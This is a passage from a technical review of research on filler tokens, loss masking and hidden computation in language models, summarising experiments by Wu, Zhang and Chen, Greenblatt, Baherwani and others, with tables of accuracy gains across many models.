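Baherwani and colleagues left filler tokens out of the loss, and their model still gained almost nothing from them. One training run isn't enough to tell whether a position's own loss interferes with useful computation. Other experiments change the loss more directly, and they bear on the claim that predicting the next token takes up some of a position's capacity, so a position with nothing to predict has more left for later answers.

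### Removing the signal from later predictions

The myopic training of Wu and colleagues does the opposite of a loss mask, keeping each position's own training signal and removing the signal from later predictions. Each position receives a copy of the earlier states that gradients can't pass through. Training can still change which information the position takes from those states, but the position's loss can't change how the earlier positions computed them.

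In the synthetic task, the target is sometimes the latest number and sometimes a sum of sines. When only 1% of targets are sums, about 90% of the numbers never enter a sum that the model has to produce. Normal training still taught the model to compute the sines in advance, and its error on the sums was 0.096. Myopic training had an error of 1.10, little better than always outputting zero.

The model also makes a prediction at every position in this task, usually by repeating the number it received there. The loss scored these predictions throughout, and the model still computed sines at those positions for later use. A model can therefore do work for later answers at a scored position, at least when the prediction there is this easy.

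On ordinary text, the training signal from later positions mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters from scratch. The loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version in which no position could read any earlier one had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The myopic model had a lower loss than the normal model at the start of a text, where there is little earlier computation to use, but a higher loss after that.

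They also trained a model that took its information about earlier positions from the already trained normal model, so it only had to make the current prediction. This lowered the loss from 3.28 to 3.26. Preparing for later tokens therefore seems to worsen a small model's current predictions very little. The experiment does not measure how much making the current prediction worsens later ones, which is what the claim about masks concerns.

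The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size in the Pythia models, but Wu and colleagues started those runs from checkpoints that had already been trained normally. Part of the gap could therefore come from myopic training disrupting behavior that the larger models had already learned. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, so there were few later tokens that preparation could help predict.

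### Zeros as filler

Wu and colleagues also ran a small test of filler, which bears more directly on unsupervised positions. They trained GPT-2-sized models to multiply numbers written with their digits reversed and padded with zeros to the same length. For example, 73 × 45 becomes "3 7 0 0 * 5 4 0 0 =". The final zeros come after the digits of both numbers, so a model can use those positions to work on the product.

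The later signal clearly mattered for multiplication. Accuracy on a four-digit number times an eight-digit number was 99% with normal training and 26% with myopic training. For the filler test, Wu and colleagues padded inputs of at most five digits with zeros, to a length of either five or ten. On the hardest problems, those with two five-digit numbers, the extra zeros raised the normally trained model's accuracy to 99% and lowered the myopic model's from 39% to 5%.

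Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to longer inputs, which make it harder for attention to find the right digits. The normal model had the same difficulty and still improved, which makes its gain more convincing. The loss apparently scored the zeros like any other token. If so, these models learned to use filler without a mask, but they needed the signal from the answer.

### Scoring every token or only the answer

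*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compares the two losses on a task that a model must solve without writing any steps. The task uses made-up facts, stated in short sentences such as "Ann 's mother is Beth". Other sentences combine two facts, as in "Ann 's mother 's boss is Carl". To complete that sentence, a model has to identify Beth without naming her and then recall her boss. Zhang and Chen call Beth the *bridge*.

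The world had two separate groups of 500 people, and each group had 5,000 single facts. The training data contained all the single facts about both groups, but its 10,000 two-step sentences were only about the first. A model could answer two-step questions about the second group only if it had learned a general way to combine facts, because nobody in that group had been the bridge between two facts in training. The next-token loss scored every token after the first, and the answer-only loss scored only the prediction at "is".

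An ordinary eight-layer transformer never got more than 1.2% of the second group's questions right under either loss, so masking everything except the answer was not enough to teach it the general method. A looped model, which runs the same four layers twice, also failed under both losses.

The mask did help with new questions about the first group, but the difference was large only when Zhang and Chen doubled the number of two-step sentences. The ordinary transformer then reached a final accuracy of 74% with the answer-only loss and 30% with the next-token loss, while the looped model reached 100% and 15%. This is some of the best evidence that scoring fewer positions can help an ordinary transformer with hidden steps. But all the models had the same number of passes over the data, so scoring every token may only have slowed learning rather than prevented it.

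Zhang and Chen designed looped models that could answer the second group's questions. After the first run through the layers, these models turn a prediction back into a token vector and store it in a slot. Later positions can read the slot during the second run, almost as if the bridge were written in the text. Baton-H stores each position's ordinary next-token prediction, while Baton-Q₀ stores a separate internal prediction that the loss never scores. The accuracies below are for the second group, averaged over four or six training runs.

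| Model | Loss covers | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baton-H | Answer only | 100% | 99% |
| Baton-H | Every token | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-H | Every token except one in two-step sentences | 93% | 6% |
| Baton-Q₀ | Answer only | 99% | 99% |
| Baton-Q₀ | Every token | 78% | 49% |

The third row leaves out only the prediction right after "Ann 's mother 's", where the next-token target is "boss". Baton-H also needs to compute at this position that Ann's mother is Beth. The slot holds whatever the position predicts, so training the position to predict "boss" keeps the slot from holding Beth. Without that target, the best accuracy rose from 0% to 93%, and accuracy on the first group from 3% to 100%.

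Here a position's own loss clearly blocked computation that a later answer needed. But the conflict is unusually severe in this design because the slot can carry only the position's prediction. In an ordinary transformer, the residual stream could hold information about both Beth and "boss". The size of the effect in Baton-H is therefore weak evidence of how much a mask would help a standard language model.

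### Where the extra targets do their damage

Baton-Q₀ avoids this conflict, but training on every token still made its accuracy rise and then fall. Zhang and Chen traced the fall to the second step. Late in training, the model still put the right bridge in the slot for most questions and correctly recalled every fact about the second group. Writing the correct bridge into the slot by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. The model had the bridge but could no longer use it properly at the position that gives the answer.

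Scoring one position had therefore damaged the computation at another. All positions use the same weights, so training one to predict "boss" can alter the computation at another. This probably explains why a mask can help even when the masked position has plenty of spare capacity, though Zhang and Chen do not determine the exact mechanism.

Zhang and Chen next tested whether memorising was the cause. Beth has ten relations in the data, such as "boss" and "birthplace", but the training sentences that begin "Ann 's mother 's" continue with only a few of them. A model can lower its loss by memorising which ones. They removed this benefit by replacing the actual next word with equal probabilities for all ten relations, and made similar changes at the other positions where the next word was uncertain. Baton-Q₀ still ended at 58%.

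Starting from these softened targets, they removed some predictions and kept others:

| Predictions in the loss, besides the answers | Final accuracy on the second group |
| --- | --- |
| All | 58% |
| All except the "boss" prediction | 99% |
| All except those in two-step sentences | 100% |
| All except those in single-fact sentences | 41% |
| Only the "boss" prediction | 37% |
| None | 99% |

A single target did nearly all the harm, and the extra targets in single-fact sentences partly protected the model, so the number of scored positions clearly isn't what matters most. The remaining predictions kept their original weights in these tests, so the gains don't come from giving the answer more weight. With ordinary next-word targets, removing the "boss" prediction helped less, raising the final accuracy from 49% to 61%.

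The models had only 3 to 7 million parameters, and every sentence followed the same template. With rotary position encoding, which is common in current language models, Baton-Q₀ lost some accuracy even with the answer-only loss, ending at 82%, although it did much worse with the next-token loss, at 35%.

### Scored tokens that teach a shortcut

A related problem appears in the star-shaped graphs that Xu and colleagues used. They scored only the first node of the path, but in the original *path-star task*, the model writes every node and the loss scores them all. In a path such as 5, 42, 8, 17, only choosing 42 requires the model to trace back from 17.

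The remaining nodes are easy to predict because training supplies the correct earlier ones. Given 42, the model can find 8 by looking up the one remaining connection that involves 42, and it can find 17 in the same way. This shortcut is known as the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its audience's reactions. Frydenlund (2025) argues in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that most of the scored tokens teach the lookup, leaving a single target to teach the search.

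With standard training, Frydenlund's eight-layer transformers failed even on graphs with nine nodes, after 100 million examples. The extra scored positions come after the model has chosen a branch, and causal attention prevents them from helping with that choice, so a lack of spare capacity at those positions can't explain the failure. They can harm the choice only through the shared weights.

Removing the shortcut tokens from the loss doesn't seem to be enough to fix the problem. Xu and colleagues' small transformer had no such tokens to learn from, and it still failed on branches of four nodes, the same length as those in Frydenlund's nine-node graphs. The two studies differ in other ways, but both suggest that one hard target gives the model too little guidance.

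Several changes made small graphs learnable:

- **Hiding part of the path.** During training, Frydenlund replaced some of the earlier nodes in the model's input with blanks or random nodes. The model then had to follow several connections to predict the next node.
- **Varying the target.** Some questions named a node partway along the branch instead of the last one, which gave the model shorter searches to practise on.
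- **Mixing lengths.** Training on graphs with branches of different lengths also provided easier examples.
- **Predicting several nodes ahead.** Frydenlund trained the model to rank all the remaining nodes on the path above the other nodes, with the nearest first.

Varying the target and mixing lengths do not remove the shortcut, but the models still learned the task. Frydenlund therefore concludes that training does not need to block the shortcut but does need to include smaller parts of the same search. None of the methods worked reliably as the graphs grew, so this conclusion explains the results on the smallest graphs better than those on larger ones.

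Extra scored text helped only when it provided that practice. Models easily learned to write the correct branch in reverse, because each node is then one lookup from the one before it. In another version, the model first wrote the two end nodes of every branch, without the nodes between them, and only 4 of 80 runs succeeded.

### Preparing digits before they are due

A signal from later predictions also doesn't guarantee that a model will prepare for them. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) propose the *minimal computation hypothesis*, that a model works out what its current output requires and has no direct pressure to work out more. They tested it by training four-layer transformers to add three-digit numbers and reading the internal state at the equals sign.

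Some models wrote the sum one digit at a time, starting with the units, and others wrote the whole number as a single token. For 347 + 231 = 578, a model that writes one digit at a time only has to predict the 8 at the equals sign. Baeumel and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each digit from the model's hidden state at that position. In the models that wrote one digit at a time, the classifiers could read the units digit, but their accuracy on the other two stayed near chance (10%). In the models that wrote whole numbers, all three digits became readable by the last layer.

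Gradients from the losses on the later digits can reach the equals sign through attention, so Baeumel and colleagues' claim that the loss gives no reward for knowing those digits in advance is too strong. A better explanation is that early preparation brought no advantage, because the model could work out the tens digit at the next position, with all its layers available again. In Wu and colleagues' task, by contrast, a model that waited would have had to compute ten sines at once.

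The result changed when the models wrote the sum in the usual order. The first digit then depends on whether there is a carry from the digits to its right, so the model needs some information about those digits before it starts writing. The classifiers' accuracy on the second digit rose from 11% to 29% in models that also read the input digit by digit, and from 12% to 69% in models that read each input number as one token.

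This fits Wu and colleagues' idea of breadcrumbs, because the model needed the carry for its current prediction and the carry also happened to be relevant to a later one. The experiment varied how the output was split into tokens, not the loss mask. A classifier can also miss information that is present in a more complicated form. Even so, the result suggests that a model may not use filler tokens left out of the loss if it can manage without them.

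### Masking prompts, reasoning and answers in fine-tuning

Studies of pretrained language models vary the loss mask in more realistic settings, but they measure accuracy, which can change for many reasons besides latent computation. Huerta-Enochian and Ko varied the prompt's weight in the loss. When the training responses were short, a small weight worked better than masking the prompt on multiple-choice and short-answer tests. A full weight worked better on tests with long answers.

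If the main effect of masking were to free prompt positions for hidden computation, complete masking should have performed best. Scoring the prompt might also help for reasons unrelated to hidden computation, perhaps by keeping the model closer to what it learned in pretraining. These results therefore don't show that prompt positions do less hidden computation when the loss scores them.

Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, masked a model's written reasoning a few tokens at a time, from the beginning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to answer yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each test question closely matched a training question with the opposite answer, so copying the answer to a similar question would fail.

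| Fine-tuning method | One cause with two effects | Chain of causes | Two causes with one effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only, no reasoning in the data | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Reasoning included and scored | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning included and gradually masked | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Gradual masking clearly helped on one kind of question and made almost no difference on the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that the masked models had moved the reasoning into their weights. However, these models still wrote out reasoning before answering the test questions, so the scores can't show that they could reason without writing it out.

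In another test, Wang and colleagues put irrelevant text in front of the reasoning in the training examples. Average accuracy fell by 16.1 percentage points for the model trained with scored reasoning and 9.2 for the one trained with gradual masking. They take this as a sign that masking made the model rely less on surface wording. But masking starts with the earliest tokens, so the irrelevant text was removed from the loss first, and the smaller drop may reflect less training on that text.

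Singh and colleagues provide a better test of masking alone. They trained Qwen3-8B on a teacher's reasoning about whether passages are relevant to a query, then measured how well it ranked new passages. Their full method moves part of the teacher's reasoning into the prompt, removes sentences that reveal the verdict, and applies the loss only to the final answer. A student trained this way scored 34.2 out of 100, compared with 31.5 for one trained to reproduce all the reasoning.

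When Singh and colleagues masked the reasoning but left it in its usual place, the score was 30.3, slightly below normal training. Masking alone did not help, so the gain depended on moving the reasoning. They also point out that the teacher's reasoning can contain the answer, so a model can learn to find it there without working it out. As in CausalFlip, the students wrote their own reasoning at test time. This comparison covers only one model.

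In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) train models to answer first and then justify the answer, with the loss covering only the justification. The justification comes too late to help the model produce that answer, but its loss can still change how the model processes the question, because the justification tokens attend to the question and all positions share the same weights.

Across ten open models, this training beat ordinary direct answering in 91% of comparisons. Most of that advantage may come from the instruction to answer first and then justify the answer, which improved results without any training in 85% of comparisons across a larger set of models. Training beat the instruction alone in 73% of comparisons. Sin and colleagues measure answers given without prior reasoning, so their study is more relevant to latent computation than the other fine-tuning studies. But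 these figures compare trained models with untrained ones, so they can't separate the effect of masking the answer from the effect of the extra training.

None of these studies varies prompt masking and then measures the uplift from filler. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same examples, one with a loss on the prompt and one without. Both would then answer new questions immediately, with and without filler. The test would compare the two copies' uplift from filler, since masking could also change accuracy in general.

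Baherwani and colleagues' comparison of loss masks came fairly close to the direct test, but their data contained little that would teach a model to use filler. Even the direct test would cover only a short period of training after pretraining, when the loss had already been applied to similar text. A negative result would therefore be weak evidence about a model that had never been trained with a loss on its prompts.

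### Whether an easy prediction is as good as none

Models have learned to use dots and zeros for hidden computation even when the loss scores those tokens. This suggests that a position with a very predictable token may be almost as free for hidden computation as one masked from the loss. This is an inference from how the loss works, and none of the experiments here tests it directly.

Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score. If $z_v$ is the score for token v, $p_v$ is its probability and y is the correct token, the gradient of the penalty is

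$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v}=p_v-\mathbf{1}[v=y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. When the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, the gradient on its score is −0.5. When the probability is 0.999, the gradient is only −0.001. A model soon reaches that level of confidence on a fixed row of dots, so the dots' own losses have little left to teach it.

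This would explain why Pfau and colleagues' models could learn to use dots that the loss scored. It also fits the gains Monea and colleagues got from moving next-word prediction to separate positions, because removing that task from a position should help more with ordinary words than with dots.

Even when the next dot is easy to predict, scoring that prediction constrains the upper layers at each dot. If they stopped predicting another dot, the loss would rise and training would correct them, whereas under a mask they could produce anything. This constraint probably uses very little of a large model's capacity, because the model can predict the next dot from the current one without any information about the question. It could use a larger share in a model with only a few layers.

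Scoring the pauses may have hurt Kim and colleagues' models, which did somewhat better when the loss did not score them. But those pauses came at the ends of reasoning steps, so to predict them the model had to recognise when a step was over, which is harder than predicting another dot after a dot.

The softened targets in Zhang and Chen's experiment show that gradient size can't be the whole explanation. A model that gave all ten of Beth's relations equal probability would have matched its target exactly, and the gradient from that prediction would have been zero. Training on these targets still ruined the model's ability to combine facts about the second group. Unlike predicting a dot, making that prediction requires the model to identify Beth and recall the list of her relations, using some of the same weights it needs for the two-step answer.

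To test whether easy predictions take very little computation, researchers could train models with two kinds of filler, one predictable and one made of random words, and mask the loss on each kind in half of the runs. If they do, masking should matter little for the predictable filler and more for the random words. The random words would have to be unrelated to the problem, and the problem would have to be too hard for the model to solve without the extra positions.

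## How much filler tokens help models that were not trained on them

Many recent models benefit from filler tokens even though, as far as outsiders know, nobody trained them to use them. The gain ranges from nothing to 30 percentage points and depends at least as much on the task as on the model.

### Null results in 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the extra tokens alone explain why written reasoning improves a model's answers. If they did, the words might reveal little about how the model reached its answer. The researchers gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model multiple-choice questions from eight tests and replaced its reasoning with rows of dots. The rows ranged in length from zero to that of the longest of 100 chains of thought for the same question. Accuracy did not rise on any of the tests, and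 on some it fell slightly as the rows grew.

Filler had little room to raise accuracy on most of these tests, because written reasoning itself raised it by less than five points on six of them and lowered it on a seventh. The exception was AQuA, a set of algebra problems, where written reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. The null result therefore depends mainly on AQuA.

Soon afterwards, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, asked several models to write out filler, such as the alphabet or a count, before answering. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not benefit. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 often made mistakes in the filler itself, such as skipping a number while counting to 20. GPT-4 improved by about ten points on GSM8K, and the gain held with a different prompt. It did not improve on number sequences, and its results on addition and common divisors were too noisy to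 interpret. Greenblatt later found no gain for GPT-4 on two other sets of mathematics problems, so the GSM8K result remains unexplained.

### Counting before the answer

In the tests without chain of thought in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt put ten solved examples in the prompt and varied the length of the filler, which was a sequence of counting numbers. For Claude models, he also began the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to write its numerical answer next.

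One of his two problem sets contains 907 competition problems, mostly from American middle-school contests and Hungarian high-school contests. A typical problem is to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. He avoided the best-known contests because Opus 4.5 could answer 80% to 90% of their problems immediately, however hard they were, which suggests it had memorized them. The other set contains generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99.

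Opus 4.5's accuracy on the competition problems rose from 45.2% to 51.0% with a count to 300 as filler. Because both runs used the same problems, even a gain of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). Other fillers worked about as well, with dots giving 50% and 300 words of dummy Latin text giving 51%.

| Accuracy with a count up to | 0 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
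| Opus 4.5, competition problems | 45.2% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 50.2% |
| Opus 4, competition problems | 37.0% | 41.1% | 43.1% | 44.0% | 41.2% | 40.6% |
| Opus 4.5, arithmetic | 46.8% | 56.5% | 58.7% | 57.5% | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-4.1, arithmetic | 15.8% | 16.0% | 14.3% | 14.5% | 11.0% | – |

Most of the improvement came from the first 30 numbers, and very long counts made some models worse. This suggests that models do not do more useful work at every extra token.

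Five models improved clearly on both sets: Opus 4, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and three versions of Claude Haiku did not measurably improve on either. General mathematical ability does not fully explain the difference. Without filler, Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B solved about the same share of competition problems (30.2% and 31.6%), but a count to 300 raised Sonnet 4's score by 5.3 points and Qwen's by only 1.1. Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on competition problems by 7 points but lowered its arithmetic score from 53.2% to 31.8%.

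Repeating the problem worked about as well as filler for the strongest Claude models and better for several others. Five copies of the problem raised Opus 4.5's score to 51.2% and Qwen3-235B's from 31.6% to 35.8%. They also raised the score of Claude Opus 3, the oldest model with a measurable gain, from 19.2% to 21.9%. On arithmetic, ten copies raised GPT-5.2's score from 25.0% to 33.3%, while filler that counted to 100 made no clear difference.

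Repeating the problem may help more models than adding a list of numbers does because every word in the second copy can attend to the whole problem. The second copy also contains the relevant words and numbers, whereas with a list of numbers the model has to bring that information in from other positions.

Opus 4.5 scored 50.4% when Greenblatt added filler without telling the model about it, but 45.8% when he told it there would be filler and left it out, so the gain doesn't seem to come from the instructions. Greenblatt acknowledges that filler might help only with calculation. Gains were larger on arithmetic than on competition problems, and even problems that require a clever idea usually end in a calculation.

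### Questions that chain several facts together

Greenblatt's second set of tests involves much less arithmetic. One question in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* asks for the motto of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the atomic number of selenium. The model has to recall that selenium is element 34, that Kansas was the 34th state, and what Kansas's motto is.

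Experiments on whether models can combine facts without writing anything down have had confusing results. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fail to combine two made-up facts learned in fine-tuning, but can succeed when one fact is made up and the other is natural. Tests with only made-up facts may therefore underestimate how well a model can combine natural ones. Tests with natural facts may overestimate this ability, because the model may have memorized the combination. Greenblatt used natural facts but combined unrelated ones, and chose question types for which always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

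| Model | Two facts, no filler | Two facts, count to 300 | Three facts, no filler | Three facts, count to 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

These gains are much larger than those on competition problems. Although the lookups have to happen in order, filler may help by letting the model complete the first one in fewer layers.

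All the models scored at or near chance on questions that chain four facts. If Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy had fallen by the same proportion with each extra step, it would still have answered about 19% of them correctly, so the drop suggests a sharper limit. That limit seems to depend on more than the number of steps, because Opus 4.5 answered more than 75% of four-step questions correctly when Greenblatt put tables of the possible facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question. Finding an entry in a table probably takes fewer layers than recalling a fact from the weights, which would leave more layers for the remaining steps.

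A single question can be misleading about how much filler helps. One question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, or lead). Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate on it from 20% to 80%, but on a larger set of questions built the same way, Gemini got 36% right with filler. The original question was probably easier than most because the number of faces on a cube is an unusually easy fact.

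The Gemini results are also less certain than those for Claude, because Google does not let users turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's reply for it, limited the reply to 20 tokens, and marked an answer wrong if the response included any reasoning. He estimated a slightly under 10% chance that undisclosed reasoning had significantly inflated the scores. The low scores on four-step questions support his estimate, since the model should have done well on them if it had been writing out its steps in hidden reasoning.

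### Thirteen models on the same problems

Baherwani and colleagues compared 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers and on arithmetic problems modeled on Greenblatt's. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and the filler was a count from 1 to 100, about 200 tokens long.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Change with filler | Multiplication, no filler | Change with filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
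| Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | +30.0 | 65.7% | +7.1 |
| Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | +3.0 | 33.2% | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | +0.1 | 98.5% | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | −2.9 | 99.3% | −0.1 |
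| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | +0.2 | 31.5% | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |

Several of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Baherwani and colleagues describe their error margins as 95% confidence intervals, but the figures match one standard error for 1,000 problems, so the true intervals are about twice as wide. The large gains for Opus 4.5 are well outside the wider intervals. None of the open models gained clearly on arithmetic, although some gained on multiplication.

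The asterisks mark three models whose providers do not let users write the start of the reply. These models can therefore ignore the instructions and write out their reasoning, in which case Baherwani and colleagues discard the answer. Models tend to do this on harder problems, so the remaining answers come mostly from easier ones.

This probably explains much of the 30-point gain for Opus 4.6. When the researchers asked it to write the counting filler itself, about 90% of its outputs contained reasoning. Judging from the error margins, its arithmetic score covers about 400 problems without filler and about 80 with it. The scores therefore describe different sets of problems, so the difference between them doesn't reliably measure the effect of filler. Results for Opus 4.5 suggest how large the distortion can be. It scored 67.4% on arithmetic with filler when 61% of its outputs contained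 reasoning, but 57% to 58% once the researchers supplied the start of the answer and the reasoning almost disappeared.

Baherwani and colleagues also tried 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, the digits of pi, random tokens, US states and dummy Latin text. Almost all helped Opus 4.5, and none lowered its accuracy. Counting worked best. Random tokens helped with arithmetic but not with multiplication. Qwen3-235B's results varied much more. All 17 kinds helped it count the variables in a short piece of code, but none helped with arithmetic. On multiplication, the result depended on both the filler and the prompt.

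Filler helped Opus 4.5 much more when it came after the question than before it. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points, while the same filler before the question raised it by 1.6. On arithmetic, accuracy rose by 6.7 points with filler after the question and fell by 1.6 with filler before it. This fits the idea that the model uses filler tokens to work on the question. When Opus 4.5 wrote the pauses itself, the gains were slightly larger, at 10.2 points on multiplication and 7.7 on arithmetic, though problems with discarded answers may have inflated them.

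### Larger gains in open models

Open models did better in experiments by Brauer and colleagues, who chose tasks with a few clearly defined steps. One task gives a list of made-up variables and asks for a value that depends on one of them. For example, if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, finding that 3da − 79 = 164 takes four small calculations. The list also includes irrelevant variables. Other tasks involve adding a number to a known numerical fact, adding two atomic numbers, or giving a letter from the name of a city or element that the question describes but does not name.

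| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | – | – |
| Sum of two atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| Letter of a name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | – |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

The scores with filler come from the kinds and lengths that worked well, so they slightly overstate the effect of an arbitrary row of dots. However, every length that Brauer and colleagues tried gave a significant gain on the equations. Kimi K2 was tested on easier equations than DeepSeek, with a multiplier that was always 2 and smaller numbers to add or subtract, so their scores on that task are not comparable.

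A small net gain in accuracy can hide many changed answers. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers, filler corrected 9% of its answers but raised overall accuracy by only about three points, so filler must also have made many correct answers wrong.

As filler, dots, counting and the alphabet gave similar gains, but numbers or letters in a scrambled order did about ten points worse on the task that adds a number to a fact. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the filler must not be disruptive and that its particular content matters little. Filler before the question gave no gain. In their tests, Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task, from 43% to 47%, but not on addition, so not all large open models have this ability.

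Kimi K2.5, unlike the other two, was trained with reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought. Brauer and colleagues suppressed this by giving it an empty reasoning section, and it still benefited from filler. It could also write the filler itself after seeing five examples, following the format in 71% of 1,300 attempts at the equations. Its accuracy on those was 28.7% with no filler, 39.2% after writing 25 dots, and 45.8% after counting to 25. Only 1% of attempts contained written reasoning, so this result avoids most of the problem with Opus 4.6. Discarding the attempts with missing or miscounted filler could still have changed the mix of problems somewhat.

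### Why similar models give different results

The studies get similar results when they test the same model in the same way. Greenblatt and Baherwani et al. both used ten examples and a count to 100 as filler on similar arithmetic problems. Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 58.7% in Greenblatt's tests and from 45.8% to 57.0% in Baherwani et al.'s. Both also found gains for Sonnet 4.5 and none for Qwen3-235B. Most of the apparent disagreement between the studies therefore comes from differences in the tests.

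How much filler helps depends most on the task. It had no clear effect on arithmetic for DeepSeek V3 or its successor V3.2, but it raised V3.2's score on multiplication by 7 points and V3's score on systems of equations by 30. Kimi K2.5 gained 15 points on the equations and nothing on arithmetic. The arithmetic problems can require seven operations, including multiplying two-digit numbers, while the equations take four and multiply only by 2 or 3. A plausible explanation is that the equations are just beyond what these models can do without filler, while the arithmetic is well beyond it.

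A test can be too easy or too hard to reveal an effect. Filler raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by almost 11 points on arithmetic but by only one point on the multiplications, where it already solved 96% and had little room to improve. Qwen3.5-397B solved under 1% of arithmetic problems in one set-up, and no kind of filler helped.

The number of solved examples in the prompt can determine whether filler helps or hurts. In one set of runs with Qwen3-235B, 13 of the 17 kinds of filler lowered multiplication accuracy when the prompt had no examples. With two examples, all 17 raised it, by an average of 3 points. A model that was never trained on questions followed by the digits of pi may need to learn from the examples that an answer comes next. The lack of solved examples in Lanham and colleagues' prompts might also have affected their null result.

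Repeating a problem seems to provide some of the same benefit as adding examples. With no examples in the prompt, five copies of the question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy at adding two facts from 64.7% to 84.7%. With ten examples and five copies, its accuracy was 85.7%. Greenblatt does not know why repetition can replace examples. Part of the gain may come from making the task clearer, which would not require any extra steps toward the answer.

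The service that runs a model can change its score. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplications on the researchers' own machines and 99.3% of the same problems through a commercial provider. That difference is larger than most of the gains from filler, so a comparison is meaningful only if both scores come from the same set-up.

### Filler compared with written reasoning

Written reasoning still helps far more than filler tokens. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of Greenblatt's competition problems with up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, compared with 45.2% when it had to answer at once and 51.0% after counting to 300. Filler improved accuracy about an eighth as much as reasoning did. Counting higher would probably not have closed the gap, since counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%.

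Reasoning also helps much more than filler on questions that require chaining facts. With reasoning, Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of these questions correctly overall. That figure includes the four-step questions, on which every model scored close to chance without reasoning. The best score with filler was 60% on two-step questions and 34% on three-step ones. Baherwani and colleagues also describe the gains from filler as small compared with those from a chain of thought on the same problems.

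These comparisons may not hold for newer models. GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of the arithmetic problems with neither filler nor visible reasoning, while GPT-5.2 solved 23.2%. Either GPT-5.5 is far better at calculating without writing, or it did some reasoning that the provider did not return. By August 2026, researchers were also running single-pass tests on Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Measuring the effect of filler on models at this level requires harder problems than these studies used and a reliable way to stop the model from reasoning in text.

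## What models hold in their internal states at filler tokens

Filler could help because a model works on the question at the extra positions, or because the extra tokens change its behavior in some other way. Researchers can't tell which from accuracy scores alone, but with an open model they can also read the internal states at the filler tokens and change them to see whether the answer changes. In DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, these states contain intermediate results for the particular question, and in DeepSeek V3 changing them affects the answer. In Qwen3-235B, at least one gain from filler remains even when the filler tokens can't attend to the question.

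### Where the answer position attends

*Reading Between the Dots* reports that, at the position where DeepSeek V3 produces its answer, between 70% and 90% of attention goes to the instructions and solved examples. This leaves about 20% for the question and any filler.

Without filler, the share of the answer position's attention that goes to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40 of 61. With filler, that share falls to 3–4% in the same layer, while the filler receives 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred. The dots direct 5–12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and later dots direct about 20% to earlier ones. Information could therefore travel from the question to the dots and from there to the answer. But any extra tokens take some attention from the others, and we can't tell from an attention weight what information a position received.

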